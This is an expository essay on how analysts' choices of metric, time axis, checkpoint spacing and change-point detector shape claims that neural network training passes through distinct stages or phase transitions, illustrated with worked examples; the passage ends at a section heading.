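# Researcher degrees of freedom in declaring stages of neural network training

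## What it means to declare a training stage, and where the analyst's choices enter

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them in steps. At each step, an algorithm runs the network on a small batch of examples, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A training run repeats this step thousands or millions of times. Researchers save copies of the network during the run, called checkpoints, and take their measurements on those copies. The starting weights and the order of the examples are set randomly, and a single number, the seed, fixes both. Runs that differ only in seed are called replicates.

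Measurements from successive checkpoints form a curve. A loss curve tracks the network's error. In reinforcement learning, where the network learns by trial and error from a score, a reward curve tracks that score. A complexity curve tracks an estimate of how intricate the network's current solution is. The most common estimate is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which depends on how quickly the loss rises around the current weights.

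Researchers often report from these curves that a run passed through stages. A stage is a stretch of training that someone claims differs in kind from the stretches before and after it. A boundary is the training step where that person says one stage ends and the next begins, and a transition is a claimed rapid change at a boundary. All three definitions refer to claims because the curve is only a series of numbers, and the boundaries are added by a person or by an algorithm that a person picked and tuned.

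Where an analyst places a stage boundary matters most when, partway through training, a model picks up a capability such as finding security holes or a harmful habit such as gaming its reward. If the change happens within a few hundred steps, developers know which checkpoints to test and where to look for a cause. If it builds up over the whole run, they have to test checkpoints throughout it, and a declared boundary would lead them to look in the wrong place.

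### Three claims under one word

A "stage" can be just a convenient description. Someone who calls the first 1,000 steps "early training" is not claiming that anything happens at step 1,000, and no data could refute the label.

A stronger claim is that some measure starts to change at a different rate. For example, the loss might fall by 0.002 per hundred steps until step 4,000 and by 0.02 per hundred steps after that. This claim is about one curve, and anyone with the checkpoints can test it.

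The strongest claim is that the network's internal mechanism for producing answers changes at the boundary. A language model might at first predict the next word from how often pairs of words occur together, and later by finding an earlier occurrence of the same phrase and copying what followed. To support this claim, researchers have to look inside the network, for instance by disabling the part that supposedly does the copying and checking whether the ability disappears.

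A change in how fast the loss falls is weak evidence that the network's mechanism has changed. The loss often drops sharply when engineers lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), even though the network has not adopted a new procedure. A network could also replace one procedure with another that works equally well, without changing the loss. Many disputes about stages arise because someone measured a change in how fast the loss fell and reported it as a change in mechanism.

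### Strict and loose senses of "phase transition"

The term "phase transition" makes this slide easier because it has exact but different meanings in physics and statistics, and most people who apply it to training curves use it in neither sense.

In *Turn and Face The Strange … Ch-Ch-Changes*, Menon and Callender give the standard physics definition of a phase transition as a point where the free energy is non-analytic, meaning that one of its derivatives jumps or otherwise breaks down. Free energy weighs a system's energy against its disorder, and the system minimises it at equilibrium. When water boils, its volume jumps, and volume is a first derivative of the free energy, so physicists class boiling as a first-order transition. When iron loses its magnetism at 1043 K, the first derivatives stay continuous but a second derivative breaks down, so physicists call the transition continuous.

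Taken literally, this definition excludes every finite system. The free energy is proportional to the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, one for each possible energy of the system. Each exponential is smooth, so a finite sum of them is smooth, and so is its logarithm. A break can appear only when the number of particles goes to infinity, a difficulty Palacios also sets out in *Phase Transitions*. One answer, given in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021), is that large finite systems represent phase transitions correctly, as "incipient singularities". This works well for a kettle, which holds more than 10²⁴ molecules, but less well for a small network with a few thousand weights.

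Machine learning borrowed the vocabulary of phase transitions from physics and substituted its own quantities. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes how training time, learning rate or model size replaces temperature, and accuracy or some other summary replaces magnetisation. Some work keeps the strict standard from physics. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a theory of how language models acquire a copying component, reserves "true" phase transitions for a large-system limit and describes the finite versions as softened. It varies the amount of training data rather than the number of training steps.

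Data also plays the role of temperature in the other exact sense, which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. Bayesian learning has no training steps. Given n examples, it assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, and the question is which region of settings holds most of the probability. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, write the free energy of a region α approximately as

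$$F_n(\alpha) \approx nL_\alpha + \lambda_\alpha \log n + c_\alpha$$

where L is the loss of the best solution in the region, λ is its local learning coefficient and c is roughly constant. The region with the lowest free energy wins. Take two solutions with invented values and ignore the constants: a simple one with L = 0.5 and λ = 5, and a complex one with L = 0.4 and λ = 10. At n = 100 the simple one scores about 73 against 86 and holds most of the probability. At n = 1,000 it scores about 535 against 469 and has lost. The two lines cross near n = 282, and that crossing is a Bayesian phase transition.

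Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a very small network that compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions, where the good solutions look like regular polygons. The formula predicted a switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples, and when they sampled from the actual probability distribution, the switch came between 600 and 700. When they trained the network in the ordinary way, the loss had plateaus separated by sudden drops. They call each such move a dynamical transition, in which training stays near one critical point of the loss (where the slope is zero) and later near another, with none in between. The estimated LLC rose in steps as the loss dropped.

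Chen and colleagues state explicitly that Bayesian and dynamical transitions need not accompany each other. They never observed the pentagon-to-hexagon switch during ordinary training. They conjecture that dynamical transitions generally have an underlying Bayesian transition, and their analysis supported this for most of those they recorded and was inconclusive for two.

*Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023), which launched a research organisation to study how structure forms during training, prompted a dispute over whether any of this holds outside toy models. It treats the occurrence of phase transitions in training as established, leaves open how common they are, and presents the programme as a good investment if many important structures form that way. A critic on the forum replied that S-shaped loss curves do occur in larger networks, but that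 no known case outside toy models clearly met the physicists' definition of a phase transition. The critic suggested that the S-shape might simply come from several parts that are useful only in combination, so that progress on each speeds up the others. A defender of the programme distinguished dynamical transitions, which are easy to establish by observation, from Bayesian ones, which had not yet been established in realistic networks, though the defender was reasonably confident that they exist. The critic ended by asking authors to say which sense they mean.

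That request was fair, and later evidence has not made it obsolete. The organisation's follow-up, *Timaeus's First Four Months*, reports that its research had substantially reduced the uncertainty about how common transitions are and whether they can be detected. Yet *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only conjecturally related to stages in ordinary training. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly reports that the programme that tracks jumps in the LLC has so far studied relatively small networks and that its validation is preliminary. When a paper on a large model reports a "phase transition" without mentioning a free energy, a limit or a posterior distribution, it is safest to take the term to mean only that a curve became steep.

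### How honest choices produce findings

The steepness of a curve depends partly on how someone measures and draws it. Psychologists have studied this sort of problem for longer than machine learning researchers have. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many decisions in collecting and analysing data where several options are defensible and the choice can change the conclusion. To show how misleading the results can be, they ran a real experiment and used legitimate statistics to reach the false conclusion that listening to a Beatles song made people almost a year and a half younger.

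They also simulated 15,000 random samples in which no effect existed, and counted how often at least one of a few reasonable analyses was significant at the 5% level. An analyst with no choice of analysis would get a false positive 5% of the time. The right-hand column below gives a rough counterpart for someone studying training curves.

| Freedom in the simulated experiment | False positives | Counterpart with training curves |
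|---|---|---|
| Two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% | Trying both loss and accuracy |
| Ten more observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | Extending the run, or adding checkpoints near a suspected boundary |
| Testing with and without an adjustment for gender | 11.7% | Analysing the curve both raw and normalised |
| Reporting any two of three conditions, or all three | 12.6% | Choosing which runs to show |
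| All four together | 60.7% | All four together |

Small freedoms in analysis also compound when declaring training stages, but the percentages from Simmons and colleagues do not carry over. Their simulations used independent observations, whereas each checkpoint develops from the one before it, so neighbouring points on a training curve are similar even when nothing of interest is happening.

Running only one analysis does not rule out an inflated false-positive rate, as *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues. Gelman and Loken distinguish running many tests and reporting the best one, which they doubt researchers regularly do, from running a single test whose details depended on the data. The second is just as much of a problem for the error rate, even though it involves no dishonesty and feels like ordinary good judgement to the analyst. For example, an analyst sees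 a bend in the loss near step 4,000, picks a smoothing window that suits a bend of that width, runs one test there and gets a clear result. Had the bend appeared at step 9,000 and been twice as wide, the analyst would have picked another window and tested there. The false-positive rate has to account for all the tests the analyst would have run on other data, as well as the one they ran.

Gelman and Loken acknowledge that multiplicity does little harm where real differences are large and measurements are precise. So if the loss halves within fifty steps in every replicate, the analyst's choice of window hardly matters. Multiplicity is a danger when the evidence for a stage is a modest bend in a noisy curve from a single run.

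Researchers also disagree when they have nothing to gain from any particular answer. The Transmitter's *Eighteen teams analyzed the same neurophysiology dataset—and got wildly different answers* describes a March 2026 hackathon where eighteen teams of neuroscientists received identical brain recordings from 18 mice. One task was to find sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of fast electrical activity, and to say which of three brain areas had the most. Twelve of the seventeen teams that answered found no difference between the areas, but they based that answer on very different counts. Some had detected almost no ripples anywhere, and others had found up to ten a minute in each area. The teams differed in their algorithms and settings, and in what they counted as a ripple. Some accepted any burst above a threshold in the filtered signal, some required a particular slow wave alongside the burst,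 and some relied on trained visual judgment.

A training stage, like a ripple, is an event that someone has to define before anyone can count it. The hackathon teams agreed much more on how well the recordings could predict a variable than on ripples, probably because classification accuracy is a single well-defined number. Similarly, two analysts should have little trouble agreeing on the loss at step 4,000, but much more trouble agreeing on whether a stage ended there.

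How much analysts appear to disagree also depends on how close two answers must be to count as the same. *Same Data, Divergent Results*, a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), summarises a project in which more than 450 researchers reanalysed the data behind 100 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. The researchers reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses. The effect size fell within a narrow band around the original in only 34% of them, or 57% when the band was four times as wide.

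### The choices, in order

Someone who declares a stage in a training run makes at least eight choices, whether or not they notice making them.

1. The metric: loss, accuracy, reward, the LLC or something else, and the data on which to measure it.
2. The checkpoints. With one saved every 1,000 steps, a gradual rise over 800 steps can look like a jump.
3. The time axis, which can count steps or examples, on a linear or a logarithmic scale.
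4. The smoothing. A moving average over twenty checkpoints turns a sudden jump into a ramp twenty checkpoints long, while a raw curve leaves noise that can pass for boundaries.
5. The detector, meaning any rule or algorithm that takes a curve and returns boundaries. The analyst's eye is one, and it comes without written settings.
6. The number of stages. Many algorithms need this in advance, and one that must return four stages will return four from a curve that has none.
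7. The tolerance: how far apart two boundaries may lie, across methods or replicates, and still count as the same boundary.
8. The name. "Stage 2" claims little. "The generalisation stage" claims a mechanism, often on the strength of a curve that shows only a rate.

With only three defensible options for each of the first seven choices, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 ways to analyse one run before anyone names a stage. In practice, few people make these choices in order. They look at a plot that someone has already smoothed and scaled, notice a bend, name it, and make the remaining choices with the bend in view. Preregistration is meant to prevent this by putting a dated analysis plan on public record before anyone sees the data.

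## Choosing the metric, the checkpoints and the time axis

The metric, the checkpoints and the time axis determine the curve that an analyst sees. A poor choice of any one can make steady improvement look like a jump or smooth out a real jump, and no detector can correct this afterwards.

### A jump made by the time axis

Suppose a network's error decays exponentially from a starting value of 1:

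$$E(t) = e^{-t/\tau}, \qquad \tau = 5{,}000 \text{ steps}$$

The error halves about every 3,470 steps throughout the run, so no step is a better candidate for a boundary than any other. On a linear axis, the curve drops from step 0 and gradually levels off.

On a logarithmic axis, where every factor of ten (a decade) has the same width, the same numbers look like three stages. The error is still at 90% at step 527, falls to 10% by step 11,513, and then stays near zero. On a plot from step 10 to step 1,000,000, the flat beginning takes up 1.7 decades, the fall 1.3 and the flat end 1.9.

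The slope on this axis is

$$\frac{dE}{d\ln t} = -\frac{t}{\tau}\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

which is steepest at t = τ. An analyst who puts boundaries at the steepest point would therefore declare a transition at step 5,000. The fall from 90% to 10% always takes a factor of about 22 in time, whatever τ is, and this makes a handy yardstick. If a drop on a logarithmic axis takes a factor of 22 or more, it is no more abrupt than steady decay from step 0.

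Logarithmic time axes also make late events look sharper than early ones of the same length. A fall that lasts 500 steps covers 0.18 of a decade if it begins at step 1,000, but only 0.002 if it begins at step 100,000, where it looks nearly vertical.

### Metrics with a threshold

Suppose a task has ten-token answers (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the network gets credit only if all ten tokens are right. If errors are independent and the network gets each token right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. In this invented run, p rises almost steadily:

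| Step | Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 2,000 | 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.006 |
| 3,000 | 0.70 | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 5,000 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 6,000 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

A plot of wrong tokens is nearly a straight line, while a plot of exact match stays close to zero until step 4,000 and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the contrast. With 100 questions, the network at step 1,000 would score exactly zero about nine times in ten and appear to lack the skill completely.

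This arithmetic was central to a dispute about language models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps in ability came from the choice of metric, and that small tests and too few large models made the problem worse. The same argument applies to a single training run, with training steps in place of model size.

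Schaeffer and colleagues rescored four GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size, but the number of token edits needed to correct an answer fell smoothly. When they enlarged the test, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that an earlier survey had labelled emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose. In some small image-compressing networks, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply.

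Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, recount an example from earlier work that shows how much the choice of metric can matter. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters (weights) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. If each answer is roughly four independent digits, those scores correspond to per-digit accuracies of 32%, 53% and 95%. By that measure, accuracy rose by about 64 percentage points per tenfold increase in size between the first two models, but by only 37 between the last two, where the original scores appear to leap.

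Berti and colleagues point out that smooth metrics can also mislead. If the right sum is 9,724, an answer of 2,724 is only one token off but wrong by 7,000. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues drew the enlarged test on a logarithmic vertical axis, where a rise from 10% to 100% looks the same size as a rise from 1% to 10%. And they question the cutoff in the BIG-Bench analysis, which counted a jump only if the whole range of scores was at least 100 times the median difference between neighbouring model sizes. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count, because their range is only 8.5 times the median difference.

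Other evidence suggests that some jumps do not depend on a threshold. Berti and colleagues describe work by Du and colleagues (2024), who tested models of three sizes at many checkpoints during training. Scores on several benchmarks stayed near chance until the training loss fell below a critical value, and the jump remained under two continuous metrics. But Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, which late in training can take many thousands of steps to fall slightly, so a score that jumps at a particular loss may still rise gradually over time. Gu and colleagues (2025) found sharp transitions in validation loss, which has no threshold, as they varied model size and the mix of training data. Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced some jumps to replicates that end in either a "success" or a "failure" cluster.

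*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) offers a different kind of counterexample, a retrieval task that a transformer (the standard design for language models) cannot solve at all with too few layers. This is a good counterexample for model size, but it has little bearing on training stages because a network normally keeps the same number of layers throughout a run.

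By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025), also covered in the survey by Berti and colleagues, pooled more than 5,700 models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Pooling may have smoothed out sudden improvements if they occur at different sizes in different model families.

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported emergent abilities of language models appear to be mirages, not that such abilities are impossible, and this limited claim has held up. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that metric choice explains some reported cases but not all, since sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics, in the losses of single examples and inside networks. An analyst who finds a jump in exact match therefore needs to check it on a continuous metric before declaring a stage.

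### Smooth totals made of jumps

Continuous metrics can mislead in the opposite direction by hiding discrete steps, because a total loss averages over many skills. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that networks learn discrete units of knowledge or skill, called quanta. The k-th most common quantum is useful on a fraction of examples proportional to k^−(α+1). If a network learns the quanta in order of frequency, the loss remaining after n quanta is proportional to n^−α, so the curve looks smooth even though it consists of discrete steps.

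One constructed dataset contains 500 subtasks that vary in frequency (α = 0.4). In each, the network has to work out whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. On every subtask the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the total loss declined smoothly.

The average loss is so uninformative because the subtasks differ widely in frequency. The most common subtask makes up about 35% of the examples, and the hundredth about 0.05%. If a network goes from guessing on the hundredth subtask to solving it perfectly, the average loss falls by only about 0.05% of its starting value. Barez and colleagues therefore warn against treating a smooth loss curve as evidence that nothing abrupt happened.

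Michaud and colleagues found a messier pattern in real language. Across language models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta, but concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) presents a rival model in which networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel.

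Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for jumps hidden in a smooth loss curve without naming the skills in advance. Their method, POLCA, tracks the loss on each example separately and divides each change in that loss among directions in weight space. It then groups examples whose losses change in similar ways along the same direction.

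They tested POLCA on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples by their ordinary loss curves, they recovered the position of the digit but not the skill of carrying a one. The group richest in carries was only 51% carries, compared with 97% when they used POLCA. They also counted groups with "hidden breakthroughs", which occur after step 1,000, where the average loss had flattened. They found these in 35.5% of the POLCA groups and in none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves.

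The first result is stronger evidence than the second, although both depend on analytical choices. POLCA forms groups separately along many directions, so it has more chances to produce one very pure group. It also discards examples whose loss rises along a direction, on average 2,361 of the 5,000 tokens. The breakthrough formula finds the point where a curve's slope changes most, and even a perfectly gradual curve has such a point. The 35.5% therefore shows that many groups had their largest change of slope late, but does not by itself show that those changes were sudden.

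Splitting the loss also brings back the problem of having many chances to find a sharp drop by luck. Michaud and colleagues recorded losses on about 10 million tokens and acknowledge that noise could have caused some of the sharp drops, since they had only one seed per model size. If noise caused a sharp drop on one token in 100,000, there would still be 100 convincing plots.

### Grokking and measures of hidden progress

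The metric matters just as much in grokking, where a network fits its training examples early, but its accuracy on unseen test examples stays near chance for a long time before rising sharply to nearly perfect. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) showed that even linear networks trained on linear tasks can grok, and that the sharp rise can be an artefact of how researchers measure accuracy.

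Suppose, for example, that each test answer has an initial error between 0.5 and 2, every error halves each 1,000 steps, and an answer counts as correct once its error is below 0.01. Accuracy is zero until about step 5,640 and reaches 100% by about step 7,640, although the errors shrink at a constant rate throughout. *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (2024) fits the same S-shaped function to training and test accuracy to compare how abruptly they rise. It also raises the possibility that a threshold of this kind produces the S shape.

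A threshold cannot fully explain the best-studied case, because the test loss, a continuous metric, also drops suddenly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right, but it took around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to generalise.

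They then worked out the finished network's method. It turns each number into rotations around a circle at five particular frequencies, adds the rotations and reads off the answer. Removing those five frequencies ruined its performance, while removing all the others improved it. From this they built two progress measures, quantities that follow a mechanism as it forms:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are left in the network's output. It falls as the rotation method begins to work.
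- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the five frequencies are missing. It is low while the network relies on memorised answers, and it rises as the network comes to depend on rotations.

The measures divide the run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Ordinary loss | Progress measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high |
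| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Both stay flat | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Excluded loss levels off, restricted loss keeps falling |

The network built its general method over about 8,000 epochs while the usual curves barely moved. The test loss fell only during cleanup, when weight decay (a constant pressure towards smaller weights) removed the memorised answers. An analyst with only the test curve would have dated the general method thousands of epochs too late.

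Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is not a sudden shift. Their data support this for the formation of the mechanism, but the total size of the weights dropped sharply during cleanup, and the network's reliance on a few frequencies increased sharply. The drop in test loss is not an effect of the time axis, because cleanup ends at only 1.5 times the training step at which it begins. The axis does change how the lengths of the phases compare, since circuit formation is 1.7 times as long as cleanup on a linear axis and 4.8 times as long on a logarithmic one.

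The phase boundaries are less definite than they look in the table. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the same measures to other mathematical operations, describes the three phases as "partially overlapping". The measures also depend on hindsight, because nobody could have known which five frequencies to follow until the run ended. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will come, and Barez and colleagues report that nearly all evidence for early warnings of this kind is still retrospective.

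### What the checkpoints can show

Even the right metric can't show what happens between checkpoints. If a score is flat up to one checkpoint, higher at the next and flat again afterwards, the change could have taken anywhere from a few steps to the whole interval between the two.

Widely spaced checkpoints can also hide abrupt drops in the loss. Suppose a network learns ten skills, each of which lowers the loss by the same amount. It learns each skill in a burst of 100 steps, with one burst in every 1,000 steps. Checkpoints every 1,000 steps give a straight line, while checkpoints every 50 steps show ten separate drops.

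The best spacing depends on when the change happens. In a run of 100,000 steps with 21 checkpoints, even spacing puts a checkpoint every 5,000 steps. Logarithmic spacing from step 10 puts each checkpoint at about 1.58 times the step number of the one before. The table gives the interval in which each schedule would place a sudden change.

| Change at step | Even spacing | Logarithmic spacing |
|---|---|---|
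| 300 | 0–5,000 | 251–398 |
| 3,000 | 0–5,000 | 2,512–3,981 |
| 32,000 | 30,000–35,000 | 25,119–39,811 |
| 82,000 | 80,000–85,000 | 63,096–100,000 |

Logarithmic spacing is more precise than even spacing up to step 10,000 and less precise after that. Its last gap is nearly 37,000 steps wide, so it cannot support any claim that a late change was sudden. Evenly spaced checkpoints include only the starting weights before step 5,000. If an analyst numbers the logarithmically spaced checkpoints from 1 to 21 and plots against those numbers, the horizontal axis becomes logarithmic without being labeled as such, and ordinary exponential decay again appears to have three stages.

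Interpolating between checkpoints does not add information. A straight line between two checkpoints has no bend, so the real checkpoints and the analyst's settings limit where a method can find bends in the interpolated curve. Kangaslahti and colleagues could measure every 20 steps because their models were small, and they warn that sparser checkpoints on larger models would leave POLCA less signal.

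### Rules for choosing and reporting

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) set a good example of reporting alternatives in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They studied a language model whose loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000, as parts of the network began to focus on grammatically related words. Its scores on a grammar test then improved. They found that these transitions remained when they used continuous metrics and when they plotted the results against the size of the weights instead of training steps. They also admitted that different training settings might make the transitions disappear.

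The following rules extend that practice to the other choices:

- Choose the metric to suit the claim. A claim about the rate of learning needs a continuous metric. An all-or-nothing metric makes sense when partial success is worthless, as with a program that either runs or does not, but the continuous version belongs beside it.
- Make the test large enough to distinguish a low score from zero. If the true success rate is 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success.
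- Split the total loss by skill or type of example, and fix the categories before looking at the curves. If an algorithm finds the categories, check them on fresh examples from another run.
- Develop progress measures on one run and test them on another. Say plainly whether they require knowledge of the finished network.
- Show the curve on linear and logarithmic time axes, and give the width of each transition both in steps and as a factor.
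- Save checkpoints on both schedules if storage allows. In the example above, the combined schedule needs only 40. Anyone who adds checkpoints after spotting a possible boundary should add them across the whole of a new run, so that the suspected region does not get special treatment.
- Repeat the analysis with every second checkpoint missing. A boundary that moves by more than the new gap depends on the sampling.
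- Report every reasonable combination, including those without a boundary. With three metrics, two time axes and two checkpoint schedules, "the boundary appears in 9 of 12 analyses" tells a reader much more than the best-looking plot.

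## Locating a boundary with change-point detection

After choosing a curve to analyze, an analyst must decide where one stage ends and the next begins. Statisticians call this problem change-point detection. A change point is a time at which a statistical property of a series changes, such as its mean, slope or variance. Estimating when a change occurred is a separate task from showing that one occurred, and the simplest rules do only the first.

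### The point of sharpest bend

Chen and colleagues, in their study of sudden drops in a language model's loss, dated their breaks with a single formula. For a curve f and a window of Δ steps, it is

$$\text{break}(f,\Delta)=\arg\max_t\;\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

The first bracket is the rise over the next Δ steps, and the second is the rise over the previous Δ steps. The formula returns the step where the first exceeds the second by the most, which is where the curve bends upwards most sharply. This works for a score that stays flat and then climbs. A loss needs the opposite sign, because its curve bends downwards when the loss starts to drop sharply. The formula as printed would instead return a point where the loss levels off.

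The formula always returns a boundary, because some step always has the sharpest bend. For the steady decay e^(−t/5,000) from the previous section, the bend is largest at step Δ, the earliest step with a full window before it. A window of 1,000 steps therefore puts the boundary at step 1,000, and a window of 5,000 puts it at step 5,000. Noise also produces boundaries, even on a straight line. With 100 checkpoints and independent noise of standard deviation σ, the sharpest bend on such a line is typically about 6σ.

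Chen and colleagues seem to have judged by eye whether a break existed. In some runs, they penalised the network throughout training for attending to grammatically related words. They marked no breaks on the attention and grammar curves of those runs because the curves did not clearly show any, although the formula would have supplied dates. They also plotted how far the attention score rose in the 5,000 steps after each break. If they had fixed a minimum rise beforehand, their rule would have tested whether a break existed as well as dating it.

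Chen and colleagues also examined five public runs of the same kind of model, but the checkpoints were too far apart to date the jump in attention or to show a clear break in the grammar score.

### Costs, penalties and search

Most detectors that look for several change points start from a cost, which measures how badly a simple model fits each segment of the curve. If the model is a constant level, the usual cost is the sum of squared distances from the segment's mean. More segments always fit better, and a curve with a boundary at every checkpoint fits perfectly, so the detector also charges a penalty β for each boundary. For K segments it minimises

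$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathcal{C}(\text{segment } i)+\beta\,(K-1)$$

*Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley, 2011) lists two standard penalties. Akaike's criterion (AIC) adds 2 for each extra parameter, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds log n, where n is the number of data points. A new boundary introduces two parameters, its position and the level of the new segment. In units of squared error, the penalty per boundary is therefore 4σ² under AIC and 2σ² log n under BIC.

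Suppose six checkpoints have losses of 5.1, 4.9, 5.0, 3.1, 2.9 and 3.0, with σ = 0.1. Treating them as one segment gives a squared error of 6.04. Adding a boundary after the third checkpoint reduces the error to 0.04, and BIC adds a penalty of 0.036 per boundary, for a total of 0.076. The best second boundary lowers the error to 0.025 but raises the total to 0.097, so the detector stops at two stages.

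With 1,000 checkpoints there are about 41 billion ways to place four boundaries, so a detector needs an efficient search. Binary segmentation finds the best single boundary, splits the curve there, and repeats the procedure on each part until no split reduces the error by more than the penalty for adding a boundary. It is fast, but it never revises earlier splits and can stop too soon. Suppose a score is 0 for ten checkpoints, 1 for the next ten and 0 for the last ten, with a penalty of 2.5 per boundary. Either boundary alone reduces the squared error by only 1.67, so binary segmentation reports no change. Both together reduce it by 6.67, which exceeds their combined penalty of 5, so the best answer has two boundaries.

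An exact search avoids this mistake by building up the answer one checkpoint at a time. Let F(s) be the lowest total cost for the first s checkpoints. If the last boundary before s falls after checkpoint t, everything up to t must already be divided in the best way, so

$$F(s)=\min_{t<s}\big\{F(t)+\mathcal{C}(t+1,\dots,s)+\beta\big\}$$

with F(0) = −β, so that the first segment is free. Killick and colleagues added a shortcut and called the result PELT, for "pruned exact linear time". If a candidate t already does so badly at checkpoint s that a boundary at s would always be better, PELT drops t for good. The answer is still exact, and in their simulations it was substantially more accurate than binary segmentation.

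PELT's speed depends on new change points continuing to appear as the data grow. Killick and colleagues note that this need not hold when someone samples a fixed period more finely, as an engineer does by saving more checkpoints from one run. But a training curve rarely has enough checkpoints for speed to matter. With 1,000 checkpoints, even the unpruned search covers only about 500,000 segments.

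### A straight line cut into five stages

An exact search finds the model that minimizes the chosen objective among models of a given type, even when all of them are wrong. Suppose a score rises linearly by a total of H over n checkpoints, with independent noise of standard deviation σ, and an analyst fits K constant levels to it.

Each of K equal segments covers a rise of H/K. Points spread evenly over a range w have a variance of w²/12, so the squared error due to the slope is

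$$n\cdot\frac{(H/K)^2}{12}=\frac{nH^2}{12K^2}$$

Segments of equal length give the lowest total error. A segment's error grows with the cube of its length, so lengthening one segment adds more error than shortening another by the same amount removes.

For n = 1,000, H = 1 and σ = 0.3, the BIC penalty is 2 × 0.09 × log 1,000, or about 1.24 per boundary.

| Stages | Error due to slope | Penalty | Total |
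|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3 | 0 | 83.3 |
| 2 | 20.8 | 1.2 | 22.1 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 2.5 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 9.2 |

The detector returns five stages, with boundaries near checkpoints 200, 400, 600 and 800. The table leaves out the small amount of noise that each extra segment absorbs, so a real run might give one stage more or fewer. Five stages beat one by 75, which looks like overwhelming evidence.

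Better data make the result worse. Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives

$$K^3\approx\frac{nH^2}{12\,\sigma^2\log n}$$

With 10,000 checkpoints from the same run, the best K is 10. Saving the weights ten times as often doubles the number of stages detected, even though the training is unchanged. Cutting the noise to 0.1 with the original 1,000 checkpoints gives 11 stages, and replacing BIC with AIC gives 8.

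The mistake comes from the candidates, which include only flat levels with jumps between them. A straight line with no boundaries has just one extra parameter, its slope, so its BIC penalty is about 0.6, and it has no error due to slope. Had the analyst included it, it would have easily beaten the five stages, with a score of 0.6 against 8.3. Any comparison of two stages with three, or of five with six, should therefore also include at least one smooth curve without stages.

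Moving one of the four boundaries by 50 checkpoints raises the squared error by only 0.25. If the curve jumped by 0.2 at that boundary, between two flat stretches of 200 checkpoints, the same move would raise the error by 1.6. A boundary that can move this far with so little added error probably lies on a slope rather than at a jump.

### Changing slopes and Bayesian versions

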